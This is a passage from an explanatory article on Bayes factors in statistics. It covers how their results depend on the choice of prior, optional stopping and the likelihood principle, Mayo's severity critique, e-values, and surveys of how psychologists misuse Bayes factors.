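| 500 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |

With 100 observations, an effect of 0.1 is only one standard error from zero. With 1,000 observations, it is 3.2 standard errors from zero, and the Bayes factor is more than 6 to 1 in favour of an effect.

Defenders of the test also say that the prior is part of the hypothesis. Rouder, Morey and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch" in testing, because a valid test has to compare the null with a well-specified alternative. On this view, a theory that allows any effect from tiny to enormous rules out little, so it deserves less credit for a small effect than a theory that predicted one. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* that changing the prior changes the question and should therefore change the answer.

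This argument supports using Bayes factors when the prior describes what someone's theory predicts, but it is a poor defence of the default prior. Nobody supposed that a picture on a web page would change turnout by a large fraction of a standard deviation, so the 35 to 1 in the Facebook example counts against an alternative that no one had proposed. Simonsohn notes that the designers of the test tell researchers to adjust the prior, but that most leave it unchanged.

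He sent a draft to three Bayesians. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed entirely with the argument, but pointed out that one can do Bayesian statistics for a lifetime without computing a Bayes factor. Wagenmakers compared the test to a flower in a desert of incoherent frequentist testing, and suggested that critics who disliked it should propose their own. To do that, a critic has to say what size of effect to expect.

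### Priors from theory and past studies

The discussion of Bem's experiments led to another paper, *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*. It criticizes psychologists for not turning their knowledge into priors, and quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's remark about making "the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg". It adds that those who use a default prior do not choose one that makes their conclusions well calibrated.

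A prior can be calibrated by making the two error rates equal. For a possible true effect of 0.2 and a study of 100 participants, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.125 makes the Bayes factor favour the correct hypothesis about 78 per cent of the time, whichever one is true. But this prior depends on the planned sample size and on one chosen effect size. It is chosen to make the test perform well rather than to represent anyone's beliefs about the effect, so it lacks part of what Jeffreys wanted from a prior.

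Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, base the prior on earlier research. If a previous study found an effect of size E, they treat effects between 0 and 2E as plausible, and smaller ones as more plausible than larger ones because published studies tend to overestimate effects. A half-normal prior represents these assumptions. It is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of E.

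The method has been applied to replications of published experiments. In one original study, 53 people held a hot or a cold pack and then chose a treat for themselves or for a friend. Those who held the cold pack were more likely to choose for themselves, with a log odds ratio of 1.26. A replication with 861 people found a log odds ratio of −0.26, slightly in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.14. For the replication, the p-value is 0.062 and BF10 is 0.04, which favors no effect by a factor of 25.

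Another study found that people who recalled behaving unethically judged a room to be 13.3 watts darker. The replication had 121 participants, enough by the usual calculation for a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. It found a difference of 5.5 watts (t = 0.17, p = 0.87). These figures imply a standard error of about 32 watts, more than twice the original effect, and the half-normal prior gives a BF10 of almost exactly 1. This replication is therefore no evidence either way, whereas the first, which was also not significant, is strong evidence against the original claim.

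This method needs a relevant earlier effect, which a new line of research may not have. The earlier estimate may also be badly inflated. If the expected log odds ratio for the hot and cold packs were 0.3 instead of 1.26, the same replication would favour the null by only 6 to 1. A replication can give strong evidence against an effect of the size first reported, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. Dienes and Mclatchie accept that someone must judge whether the prior represents the theory, and that others may disagree. They regard such disagreement as ordinary scientific debate about what a theory predicts.

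### Using part of the data to set the prior

Intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors avoid the need for outside knowledge. James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor starts with a prior too vague for a test, uses a small part of the data to turn it into a proper distribution, and tests the hypotheses on the rest. It then averages the results over the possible choices of that small part. Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor does something similar without splitting the observations, by raising the whole likelihood to a small power b. With a flat prior on a normal mean and a known standard deviation, it comes to

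BF10 = √b × exp[(1 − b) × z²/2]

The arbitrary height of the flat prior cancels, so Bartlett's problem does not arise. But the result now depends on b, the fraction of the data used for the prior, as it did before on the prior's width. For a z of 2.5 and 100 observations, using one observation's worth of data (b = 0.01) gives a BF10 of 2.2, the same as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. Using five observations' worth gives 4.4. Researchers must choose how much data to use for the prior instead of judging which effects are plausible, and knowledge of the subject does not help them make that choice.

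### Calculating the Bayes factor for many priors

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the Bayes factor over a range of priors to check whether reasonable changes alter the conclusion, not to find one correct prior. The recalculation takes seconds for a t-test. In a complex model, each new prior may require a fit that takes hours or days, so researchers often lacked the time to check more than a few.

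Two methods published in 2026 make this much cheaper. Bartoš and colleagues treat the width of the prior as an unknown quantity, give every width in the range equal weight, and fit this larger model once. The posterior density of each width is then proportional to the marginal likelihood of the data at that width. If the Bayes factor at one width γ₀ is known, the value at any other width γ is

BF10(γ) = BF10(γ₀) × posterior density at γ / posterior density at γ₀

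In the example of 100 measurements with a z of 2.5, a width of 10 standard errors gives a BF10 of 2.2. The posterior density is 2.5 times as high at a width of 2.3 standard errors, so BF10 at that width must be 5.5. The method also works for several prior settings at once, though the density gets harder to estimate with each additional setting.

Hu and McEwen estimate the marginal likelihood under a new prior by reusing random draws from a posterior distribution that a researcher has already computed. They weight each draw by the ratio of its density under the new prior to its density under the old one, resample the draws by these weights, and compute the estimate from the result. In a cosmological example, this took as little as 1/6,000 of the computation needed to start again. The method fails if the new prior gives high probability to values that the old draws hardly include, but a diagnostic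 detected the failures in their tests.

Even with faster computation, an analyst still has to decide which priors to include in the range. Wagenmakers's group checked many priors for Bem's data and found that their conclusion held, but Bem and colleagues used a narrower prior and reached the opposite conclusion. An analyst can make almost any result look robust by choosing a small enough range, or fragile by including absurd priors. A sensitivity analysis is most useful when the researcher justifies the range before seeing the data.

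Bayes factor functions, which Valen Johnson and two colleagues introduced in 2023, make it easier to interpret how a Bayes factor varies with the prior. They plot the Bayes factor against the effect size that the alternative hypothesis predicts, rather than against a technical setting such as the width of a Cauchy distribution. Readers can then look up the Bayes factor for the effect size that interests them.

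For tests of a mean, *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) recommends a prior with two peaks, one at the predicted effect and one at its mirror image, that falls to zero at the null value. In its first example, with 100 observations and a z of 1, the Bayes factor favours the null by about 2.7 to 1 when the alternative predicts effects around 0.12 standard deviations, by 20 to 1 when the predicted effect is 0.32, and by about 150 to 1 when it is 0.5.

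A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give a Bayes factor of only about 3 to 1 for the null from the same data. The normal prior is densest around zero, whereas the two-peaked prior has almost no weight there, so evidence for a true null builds up much faster with the two-peaked prior. That evidence also supports a narrower conclusion, because data that favor the null by 150 to 1 over effects around 0.5 are still compatible with an effect of 0.05. As the predicted effect approaches zero, the Bayes factor returns to 1.

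The curve still depends on the family of priors and on a setting for how tightly the weight clusters around the peaks. Datta and colleagues choose a value that puts about 90 per cent of the weight between 0.2 and 0.8 when the predicted effect is 0.5, which suits psychology better than it would suit a study like the one on Facebook. For two groups of 15 and a t of 3.05, the curve peaks at a BF10 of about 24, for a predicted effect of 0.68. Only someone who had predicted an effect of about that size before seeing the data can claim the 24 as evidence. Other readers may be tempted to quote it, but it shows them only the largest Bayes factor that this family of priors could have given.

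## Do stopping rules and searches for effects change the evidence?

Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. To calculate a p-value for a bias towards heads, we also need to know why the tossing stopped.

If the plan was to make 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme as the observed 9 heads are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. They account for 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are 9 or more heads before the third tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5 per cent level only under the second plan.

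The Bayes factor does not depend on the plan. The probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ with 12 planned tosses and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ with the third-tail rule, which allows fewer orderings because the last toss must be a tail. The constant multiplies both marginal likelihoods, so it cancels in their ratio. With a uniform prior on θ, BF10 is 4,096/2,860, or 1.4, under both plans. If the alternative allows only a bias towards heads, BF10 is 2.7 under both.

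### The likelihood principle

The likelihood principle is the claim that all the evidence in the data about a parameter lies in the likelihood function. It implies that two results carry the same evidence if their likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor, as they do here. Jeffreys accepted the principle, and so does any Bayesian whose prior does not depend on the design of the experiment. P-values violate it because they include the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the stopping plan determines which results those are.

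People who accept the principle find it absurd that the p-value can change from 0.073 to 0.033 when nothing about the coin or the tosses has changed. Chugg and colleagues retell a story about a statistician who analyses voltage readings and then learns that the meter goes no higher than 10. No reading came near 10, but the p-value has to change because the meter would have cut off higher readings. The engineer who took the readings says she would have switched to a better meter for those, so the original p-value is correct. The next day she finds that the better meter was broken, and the statistician tells her that the analysis needs changing again.

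In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two milder ones. One is that a summary that captures everything the data contain about a parameter also captures all the evidence about it. The other is that only the experiment performed matters, so if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the one not chosen is irrelevant. Many frequentists find both plausible, but the likelihood principle rules out their usual methods. Mayo argues that Birnbaum's proof is unsound, and statisticians still disagree about it.

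Frequentists have a simpler reason to care about the plan, which is that it affects how often an experimenter gets a misleading result.

### What repeated looks do to a p-value

Deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the data so far is called optional stopping. Suppose a researcher tests a true null hypothesis at equally spaced points during a study and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. For normal data with a known standard deviation, the chance of a false rejection rises with the number of looks:

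| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the null is true and a researcher keeps testing as data accumulate without limit, a false rejection is certain, because z keeps fluctuating and eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed value.

A few extra looks at the data can noticeably raise a test's error rate. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* describes a researcher who tests an initial sample and, if the result is not significant, adds up to four further samples, each a quarter the size of the first. Testing only at the first and last of these five looks would raise the error rate to 8 per cent, and the three in between raise it further. The article calls a frequentist analysis that ignores such a stopping rule "really no better than making up data". According to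 *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping*, researchers widely regard stopping at p < 0.05 as a questionable practice.

Frequentists can still look at the data early if they plan for it. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent. Unplanned looks are the difficulty. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* describes a hypothetical researcher who planned to record from the brains of 40 children with severe epilepsy and finds the evidence overwhelming after 20. She can stop there if she uses a Bayes factor, and it would be wrong to put another 20 children through the procedure merely to preserve the meaning of a p-value.

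### What a Bayes factor guarantees

A Bayes factor also limits how often optional stopping misleads, at least when the null hypothesis is simple, meaning that it fixes the probability of every possible result. If such a null is true, then

Pr(BF10 ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until BF10 first reaches 20. Every sequence of tosses that ends at that point is at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The total probability of these sequences is therefore also at least 20 times as large under the alternative as under the null. Since the total under the alternative cannot exceed 1, the total under the null is at most 1/20. Even with unlimited tosses, someone trying to reach a BF10 of 20 against a fair coin will fail at least 95 per cent of the time.

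The bound also holds for a composite alternative, as long as its prior is fixed in advance, but it is weak for small Bayes factors. For a BF10 of 3 it is only one in three, and someone who keeps tossing a fair coin indefinitely will reach 3 nearly that often. There is also no matching limit on false support for the null when a real effect is small.

In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo writes that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null. This is true only if the alternative can be chosen to fit the data. Her calculation compares the null with the best-fitting value, which gives a ratio of exp(z²/2) that can grow without limit as z changes during sampling. A Bayes factor whose prior was fixed beforehand satisfies the bound. Mayo discusses the bound but treats it as a special case in which both hypotheses must be simple, when only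 the null has to be.

Her argument is stronger for an example that Peter Armitage gave in 1962. He considered a Bayesian who has a flat prior over all effects, with no lump of probability at zero. This person's 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so an experimenter who keeps collecting data until z passes 1.96 can guarantee that the interval excludes zero, even if the true value is zero. Jerome Cornfield replied in 1966 that anyone who worries about this must think the null could be true, and should give it some prior probability. Doing so restores the bound, but the justification for that lump of probability is itself in dispute.

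### Where the guarantee fails

If the null is composite, the bound holds only on average over the null's own prior, and the error rate can be much higher for some of the parameter values the null allows. In an artificial example, the null hypothesis is that a coin came from a machine that makes 99 per cent fair coins and 1 per cent with a 0.9 chance of heads, and the alternative is that the coin has a 0.8 chance of heads. Eight heads in a row give a BF10 of 20.5. If the machine produced a 0.9 coin, the null is true, but an experimenter willing to keep tossing will reach a BF10 of at least 20 against it more than 93 per cent of the time. The average error rate over all the machine's coins is still below 5 per cent because such coins are rare.

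Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, prove that this problem does not affect some composite nulls. The null in Jeffreys's t-test does not specify the standard deviation σ, but with his 1/σ prior the bound holds for every value of σ, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. "Stop when BF10 reaches 20" meets this condition, but "stop when the sum of the squared readings reaches 20" does not, because changing from metres to centimetres would change when the experiment stops. No such result covers the common tests of two proportions, where the null does not specify the shared proportion.

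Some default priors also depend on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian who uses them has to ask about the plan too. One standard default for a coin's chance of heads, also named after Jeffreys, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 than to middle values. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, this prior gives a BF10 of 1.1 for 9 heads and 3 tails. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the same general rule leads to a different prior, which is improper, so the Bayes factor is undefined.

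De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a similar difficulty in regression. A researcher tests how fertilizer affects wheat in 20 pots given different doses, and plans to add 20 more. A popular default prior depends on the doses used. If the researcher checks the results after 23 pots, it is unclear whether to use the prior for 23 pots or the one for 40, and the two priors give different answers.

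### Do the odds keep their meaning?

Many Bayesians want posterior odds of 10 to 1 to mean that the alternative is ten times as probable as the null, regardless of when the experiment stopped, and do not aim to control error rates. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to test whether the odds keep this meaning under optional stopping, which he declared no problem for Bayesians. The mean was zero under the null and was drawn from a standard normal distribution under the alternative. Rouder simulated many experiments under each hypothesis, stopping each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations, and then grouped them by their final odds. Those that ended at, say, 3.5 to 1 for the null had come from the null about 3.5 times as often as from the alternative.

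Each data set with a Bayes factor of c is c times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so the same is true of any collection of such data sets. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains, a stopping rule makes some data more common, such as those with a p-value just below 0.05, but it does so under both hypotheses.

De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation and got the same result. They then ran it with one change, fixing the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing it from the prior. The default Cauchy prior gives that value reasonable weight. The reported odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size but seriously off with optional stopping, where experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence for an effect.

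A calculation for Rouder's set-up shows why. After only 4 observations, BF10 reaches 10 only if the sample mean is about 1.4 standard deviations from zero. A true effect of 0.3 produces a mean that large, in either direction, just 2.3 times as often as no effect does. After 25 observations, a mean of 0.57 is enough, and an effect of 0.3 produces it 12 times as often as no effect does. The reported 10 to 1 is right on average across the large and small effects in the prior. If large effects never occur in the field, an early 10 to 1 is much weaker evidence.

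De Heide and Grünwald argue that the odds are correct only if the prior describes the effects that researchers actually meet, and that few users of default priors believe it does. If a fertilizer experiment measured effects in metres, a standard Cauchy prior would give more than a 5 per cent chance that the fertilizer adds at least 6 metres to the average height of corn. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use the default prior for a coin whether they would accept a small bet that is favourable to anyone who believes that prior, and most refused. Rouder's defenders can fairly object that no test gives correct odds for every possible effect size, but de Heide and Grünwald do not ask for that.

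The published version of the paper has a milder title, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020), which summarises the evidence better. Optional stopping makes the result more sensitive to the prior, which is a reason to choose the prior more carefully but not necessarily to fix the sample size. A simulation study by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017), which de Heide and Grünwald describe, found that the default t-test does well even by frequentist standards. A researcher who collects at least 20 observations and then stops when the Bayes factor reaches 7 either way has less than a 4 per cent chance of missing an effect of 0.3 or more, and needs fewer observations on average than with an ordinary t-test. Hendriksen and colleagues advise more caution when the stakes are high, as in a trial that decides whether a drug goes on sale, especially if the null is composite.

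### Searching for an effect

Besides choosing a stopping rule, investigators can improve their chances of an impressive result by testing many hypotheses and reporting the best one. In Mayo's example, a clinical trial finds no overall benefit, and the investigators then search the data for some group of patients who did better on the treatment.

The Bayes factor for a group is the same whether the investigators chose the group in advance or found it by searching. Suppose each group has 100 observations and the alternative has a unit-information prior. A BF10 of 3 then requires a z of 2.6, and chance alone produces a z at least that large, in either direction, 0.9 per cent of the time. If the treatment does nothing, at least one of 20 separate groups will have a BF10 of 3 or more in 16 per cent of trials. With 100 groups, this will happen in 58 per cent of trials.

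Bayesians usually reply that the prior odds should account for the search. If the treatment might work in one of 100 groups, and nobody knew which, the prior probability that it works in a particular group is a hundredth of the probability that it works in any of them. The Bayes factor for the hypothesis that it works in exactly one group is the average of the 100 separate Bayes factors. If the largest is 3 and the others average 0.2, as they typically will when the treatment does nothing, the overall BF10 is 0.23, which favours no effect by more than 4 to 1.

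The same reasoning applies to an extreme case that Mayo takes from the statistician George Barnard. For any data, someone can propose the hypothesis that those data were bound to occur. After 100 tosses, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce this exact sequence has a Bayes factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over a fair coin. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses, one for each sequence. If they share a prior probability equally, each gets only 1/2¹⁰⁰ of it, which cancels the Bayes factor.

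Mayo answers that appealing to low prior probabilities misidentifies the fault. She compares the investigators to a marksman who fires at a barn and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. The marksman's claim to be a good shot may be believable, but the method is at fault because it would have produced a cluster inside a target whether or not the claim was true. She adds that Bayesians break their own rules if they change a prior because of how someone ran an experiment.

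The second point does not apply to the 100 groups, since each group's prior was low before anyone searched. The first point is harder to answer. Suppose that 20 hypotheses are all plausible on independent grounds, so none has a low prior. A Bayesian can then treat each result separately, and the other 19 do not weaken the evidence for the best one. Mayo would still discount it because the search made some impressive result likely, so the two sides do disagree in this case. Someone asking whether this hypothesis is true can follow the Bayesian, but an editor who wants to limit false reports in a journal has reason to follow Mayo.

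Readers can make either correction only if they know about the search. If the investigators report one group and hide the other 99, readers cannot average the Bayes factors or adjust the p-value.

### Is the better of two hypotheses well tested?

Mayo's article is a reply to van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who tried to give severe testing a place in Bayesian statistics in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022). On Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the test would probably have produced a result that agreed less well with the claim had the claim been false. For a mean μ, the severity of the claim that μ exceeds some value is the probability of getting an estimate no larger than the observed one if μ were exactly that value.

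The two sides discuss an accident at a water plant. The discharged water should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1.

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| Mean above 150 | 0.98 |
| Mean above 151 | 0.84 |
| Mean above 152 | 0.50 |
| Mean above 153 | 0.16 |

The data therefore support some excess over 150 but not an emergency. Van Dongen and colleagues object that the severity of "above 153" would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees. Mayo replies that the test of the normal value would change completely, since 152 would be more than 50 standard errors above normal and would suggest a faulty thermometer. The severity numbers equal the posterior probabilities that a Bayesian with a flat prior would give these claims. Mayo rejects that reading, but in simple cases like this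 one the two schools get the same numbers and disagree about what they mean. The numbers differ when there is a search or a stopping rule.

Van Dongen and colleagues think that Mayo neglects how specific a theory's predictions are. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain on three days next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. If it rains on exactly those days, the second theory's success is far more impressive. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of 30, so if the first theory makes them all equally likely, the Bayes factor favours the second by 4,060 to 1. They call a test severe if it can be expected to produce a large Bayes factor in either direction, and specific predictions make that more likely.

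Mayo objects that such a test may compare two bad hypotheses. Van Dongen and colleagues had used swans to argue that the difficulty of a test depends on the alternative. If the claim is that 90 per cent of swans are white and the only alternative is that all swans are black, one white swan is enough to decide between them. Mayo replies that the Bayes factor for "90 per cent" is then infinite, but one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 50 per cent or 30 per cent. If 3 swans out of 10 are white, the Bayes factor over "all black" is still infinite, although the data are about 30,000 times as probable if 30 per cent of swans are white as if 90 per cent are. She calls it the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism to take data as good evidence for a hypothesis because they fit one rival worse, when the two hypotheses do not cover all the possibilities.

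This is a danger for anyone who reports "strong evidence for H1" without saying what H1 was compared with. The problem lies in the choice of alternative, not in the Bayes factor itself. If the alternative to "90 per cent" is a uniform prior over all proportions, one white swan gives a Bayes factor of only 1.8 in favour of 90 per cent, and 3 white swans out of 10 give about 10,000 to 1 against it. Mayo accepts that such an alternative covers every possibility, but objects that the result then depends on the prior and can favour a null that is slightly false.

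She has a stronger case against the definition of evidence that van Dongen and colleagues offer near the end of their paper. They say we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence was low. But they also accept that the severity of a test does not change the evaluation of its data. These positions contradict each other, because the probability of misleading evidence depends on the design. They could avoid the contradiction by using severity only to choose between experiments. Richard Royall openly took that position, holding that the probability of misleading evidence matters for planning a study but not for interpreting its results.

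Mayo had made much the same complaint in a blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022). She suggests that researchers who report a Bayes factor should also report how severely the data tested the claim. Bayesians can do this, and readers who care about error rates would then have the information they need.

### E-values

E-values are meant to provide both error control and a graded measure of evidence in a single number. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. Larger e-values are stronger evidence against the null.

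Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet. Suppose someone offers even odds on every toss of a coin, which is a fair price if the coin is fair. A gambler starts with one dollar and always stakes a fifth of the current total on heads, so each head multiplies the total by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. After 61 heads and 39 tails, the gambler has

1.2⁶¹ × 0.8³⁹ ≈ 11.2 dollars

This is the Bayes factor in favour of a 0.6 chance of heads over a fair coin. If the coin is fair, no rule for how much to bet or when to stop has an expected profit, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5 per cent. So if a gambler gets rich, we have reason to doubt that the odds were fair.

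A Bayes factor against a simple null is always an e-value if its prior was fixed in advance. A Bayes factor against a composite null usually is not, because its expected value is 1 only on average over the null's prior. The t-test with the 1/σ prior is an exception. Chugg and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, for any prior on the alternative, exactly one prior on the null makes the Bayes factor an e-value. That prior can be one that nobody would choose to describe their beliefs.

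A simpler method, universal inference, divides by the null's highest likelihood instead of its average likelihood. For the machine that makes fair coins and a few 0.9 coins, eight heads in a row gave a BF10 of 20.5 in favour of a 0.8 coin. Universal inference compares the 0.8 coin with the 0.9 coin, the best-fitting coin under the null, and gives an e-value of 0.39, which removes the false alarm.

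E-values from successive studies can be multiplied, even if the first result decided whether there would be a second study. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial of 50 patients with a p-value of 0.1, after which the researchers' boss pays for 30 more. The standard ways of combining p-values don't work here, because they assume that the second study would have taken place whatever the first found. Even if the boss changes her mind and the trial stops at 50, the original p-value is invalid, because other results would have led to a larger trial. E-values avoid this problem because they work like a gambler's winnings, and the winnings from the first study can be bet on the second.

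Chugg and colleagues compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria that statisticians of different schools have proposed for a measure of evidence. These are some of the results, with likelihood ratios between two simple hypotheses and Bayes factors with priors chosen by the analyst:

| Criterion | P-values | Likelihood ratios | Bayes factors | E-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
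| Limits the rate of false alarms | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Needs no alternative hypothesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means the same at every sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combines studies when one leads to the next | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows optional stopping within a study | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | Some, in part |

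No e-value meets all 21 criteria, but each criterion is met fully or in part by at least one e-value. Chugg and colleagues also conclude that, among measures that can handle composite hypotheses, e-values satisfy the most criteria, even counting only those that every e-value meets. Their table does not support this, since it shows that every e-value fully meets 12 of the criteria, while a Bayes factor with a subjective prior fully meets 14. They warn against treating the list as a scorecard, and the count matters less than which criteria a reader needs. A reader who must limit false alarms has a reason to prefer e-values, but one who accepts the likelihood principle has little reason to give up Bayes factors.

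The entry on alternatives needs explaining, since a gambler must bet on something. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that uses file compression. If a program such as zip shortens a string of supposedly random bits by 20 bits, the e-value against randomness is 2²⁰, or about a million. The program implies a probability for every string, but nobody believes that the generator produces strings with those probabilities. The result is strong evidence against the null but not for any plausible alternative.

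For the same reason, a small e-value is not in general evidence for the null. A gambler who starts with one dollar and never bets always ends with one dollar, however unfair the odds. As an e-value, the product of 0.632 from Bem's nine experiments on precognition means only that this way of betting against chance lost money, not that the data support chance.

E-values usually require more extreme data than p-values. For a normal estimate with a known standard error, a Bayes factor against zero cannot reach 20, whatever prior was fixed in advance, unless the estimate is at least 2.45 standard errors from zero. A one-sided p-value falls below 0.05 at 1.64 standard errors. A bet that pays 20 dollars if that p-value is 0.05 or less, and nothing otherwise, is also an e-value and reaches 20 at the same point. But it pays the same for an estimate 2 standard errors above zero as for one 5 above,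 and nothing for one just short of 1.64. The usual graded formulas for converting a p-value into an e-value require even more extreme data than the Bayes factor. The function ξp^(ξ−1), from which Sellke and colleagues derived their ceiling, is an e-value if ξ is chosen beforehand. With ξ at one half, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and the p-value must be about 0.0006 for the e-value to reach 20. A researcher who is certain to analyse the data only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, would be meeting this stricter standard for protection that the study does not need.

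## How do researchers use and misread Bayes factors?

Many researchers who now compute Bayes factors learned significance tests at university and probably taught themselves Bayesian tests. *A review of applications of the Bayes factor in psychological research* (2022) describes a steady rise in attention to the method over 25 years. The free programs BayesFactor and JASP have made a Bayesian t-test as easy to run as an ordinary one. Both supply a default prior, so the user need not choose one.

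Bayes factors appeal to researchers mainly because they can support the null. Dienes (2015) complains that a significance test models only the null, yet researchers use it to choose between the null and an alternative. When a result is not significant, they hope to learn from a Bayes factor whether the effect is absent or the study was too small. In a 2024 survey of 167 articles, mostly in psychology, 27 (16 per cent) mentioned using Bayes factors to follow up non-significant results. Other researchers may have had the same motive without stating it.

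A researcher who computes Bayes factors only for non-significant results can find support for the null, or little evidence either way, but never strong support for an effect. When a two-sided p-value is above 0.05, BF10 cannot exceed about 2.4 under any symmetric prior whose density never increases with distance from the null. Results just below 0.05 go unchecked, though a Bayes factor would often have shown that they were weak evidence. In one of the 27 articles, the researchers worried that they had tested too few people, so they ran a Bayesian t-test whenever the ordinary one was not significant. The Bayesian test can show that the data are uninformative, but it cannot make up for a small sample.

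### Two surveys of published articles

In *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022) examined how psychologists report Bayes factors. They searched Google Scholar in November 2020 for works containing "psychology", "Bayes factor" and "Bayesian test", and got 408 results. Removing methodological papers, work from other fields, duplicates and drafts left 73 articles. They read ten closely, listed eight questionable practices, and checked every article against the list. They found at least one of the practices in 67 articles (92 per cent).

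All three of them also took part in the 2024 survey, which extended this work. It added newer articles and articles from a second database to the original 73. Its five authors first graded the same ten articles to align their standards. They also revised the list, dropping two practices that could occur just as easily with p-values. Of the 167 articles, 149 (89.2 per cent) had at least one questionable practice and 104 (62.3 per cent) had two or more.

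| Practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting evidence for one hypothesis without mentioning the other | 104 | 62.3% |
| Declaring that an effect exists or does not exist | 59 | 35.3% |
| Leaving it unclear which priors were used | 50 | 29.9% |
| Reading the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 34 | 20.4% |
| Defining the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 22 | 13.2% |
| Giving no reason for the chosen priors | 18 | 10.8% |
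| Describing the priors incompletely | 10 | 6.0% |
| Interpreting only a range or label, such as "above 10" | 9 | 5.4% |
| Treating the Bayes factor as a measure of effect size | 7 | 4.2% |
| Treating an inconclusive Bayes factor as evidence of no effect | 6 | 3.6% |

Another 59 articles justified their prior only by calling it the default. The survey recorded this but did not count it as questionable. Only 26 articles (15.6 per cent) mentioned a sensitivity analysis.

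### Why these practices are errors, and how much they matter

Researchers' most common mistake is to write that a Bayes factor supports the null without naming the alternative. Because a Bayes factor is a ratio, the same data can support the null when it is compared with one alternative and count against it when it is compared with another. Much of the 62 per cent may be harmless shorthand, though, since readers can fill in the alternative if the article describes it in the methods section.

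They cannot do so if the prior is missing too, as it was in 35 of the articles, or 21 per cent. Tendeiro (2019), in *My Current Views Over the Bayes Factor*, a set of slides for a talk, shows how much the choice of prior can change the result. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, four different priors on the chance of heads give values of BF10 from 0.09 to 1.55. The lowest value, which is strong evidence for a fair coin on the usual scales, comes from a prior that puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. Someone who reads only that the data "strongly support the null" cannot tell that the rival hypothesis was a coin that almost always lands the same way.

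Researchers who read a Bayes factor as posterior odds leave out the prior odds. Wong and colleagues quote an article that reported a BF01 of 5.88 for a correlation and concluded that the null was about six times more likely than the alternative. That conclusion is right only for someone who began with even odds. Only one of the 73 articles gave a reason for its prior odds.

The data usually don't justify declaring that an effect is absent. One article in the 2024 survey reported no difference between two conditions for six-year-olds based on a BF10 of 0.42, which means that the data were only 2.4 times as probable without a difference as with one. A study of nicotine in Wong and colleagues' sample had even less support for its claim of no association, since its BF10 of 1.17 very slightly favours an association.

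A Bayes factor also does not measure the size of an effect, and two studies with the same Bayes factor can leave very different effect sizes plausible. With the default t-test, an observed effect of 0.14 standard deviations in 34 people gives a BF01 of 4, and so does an effect of 0.07 in 738 people. In the small study the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a medium-sized effect is still possible. In the large one it runs from about 0 to 0.14, which rules out everything but a very small effect.

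Some researchers test a different hypothesis from the one they hold. The nicotine researchers predicted that the drug would make pupils smaller, but they tested for a difference in either direction. Researchers who use p-values can correct this by halving the p-value when the effect is in the predicted direction. Bayes factors can't be corrected by a fixed rule like this, because the directional alternative needs a new prior, and how much that changes the Bayes factor depends on the data.

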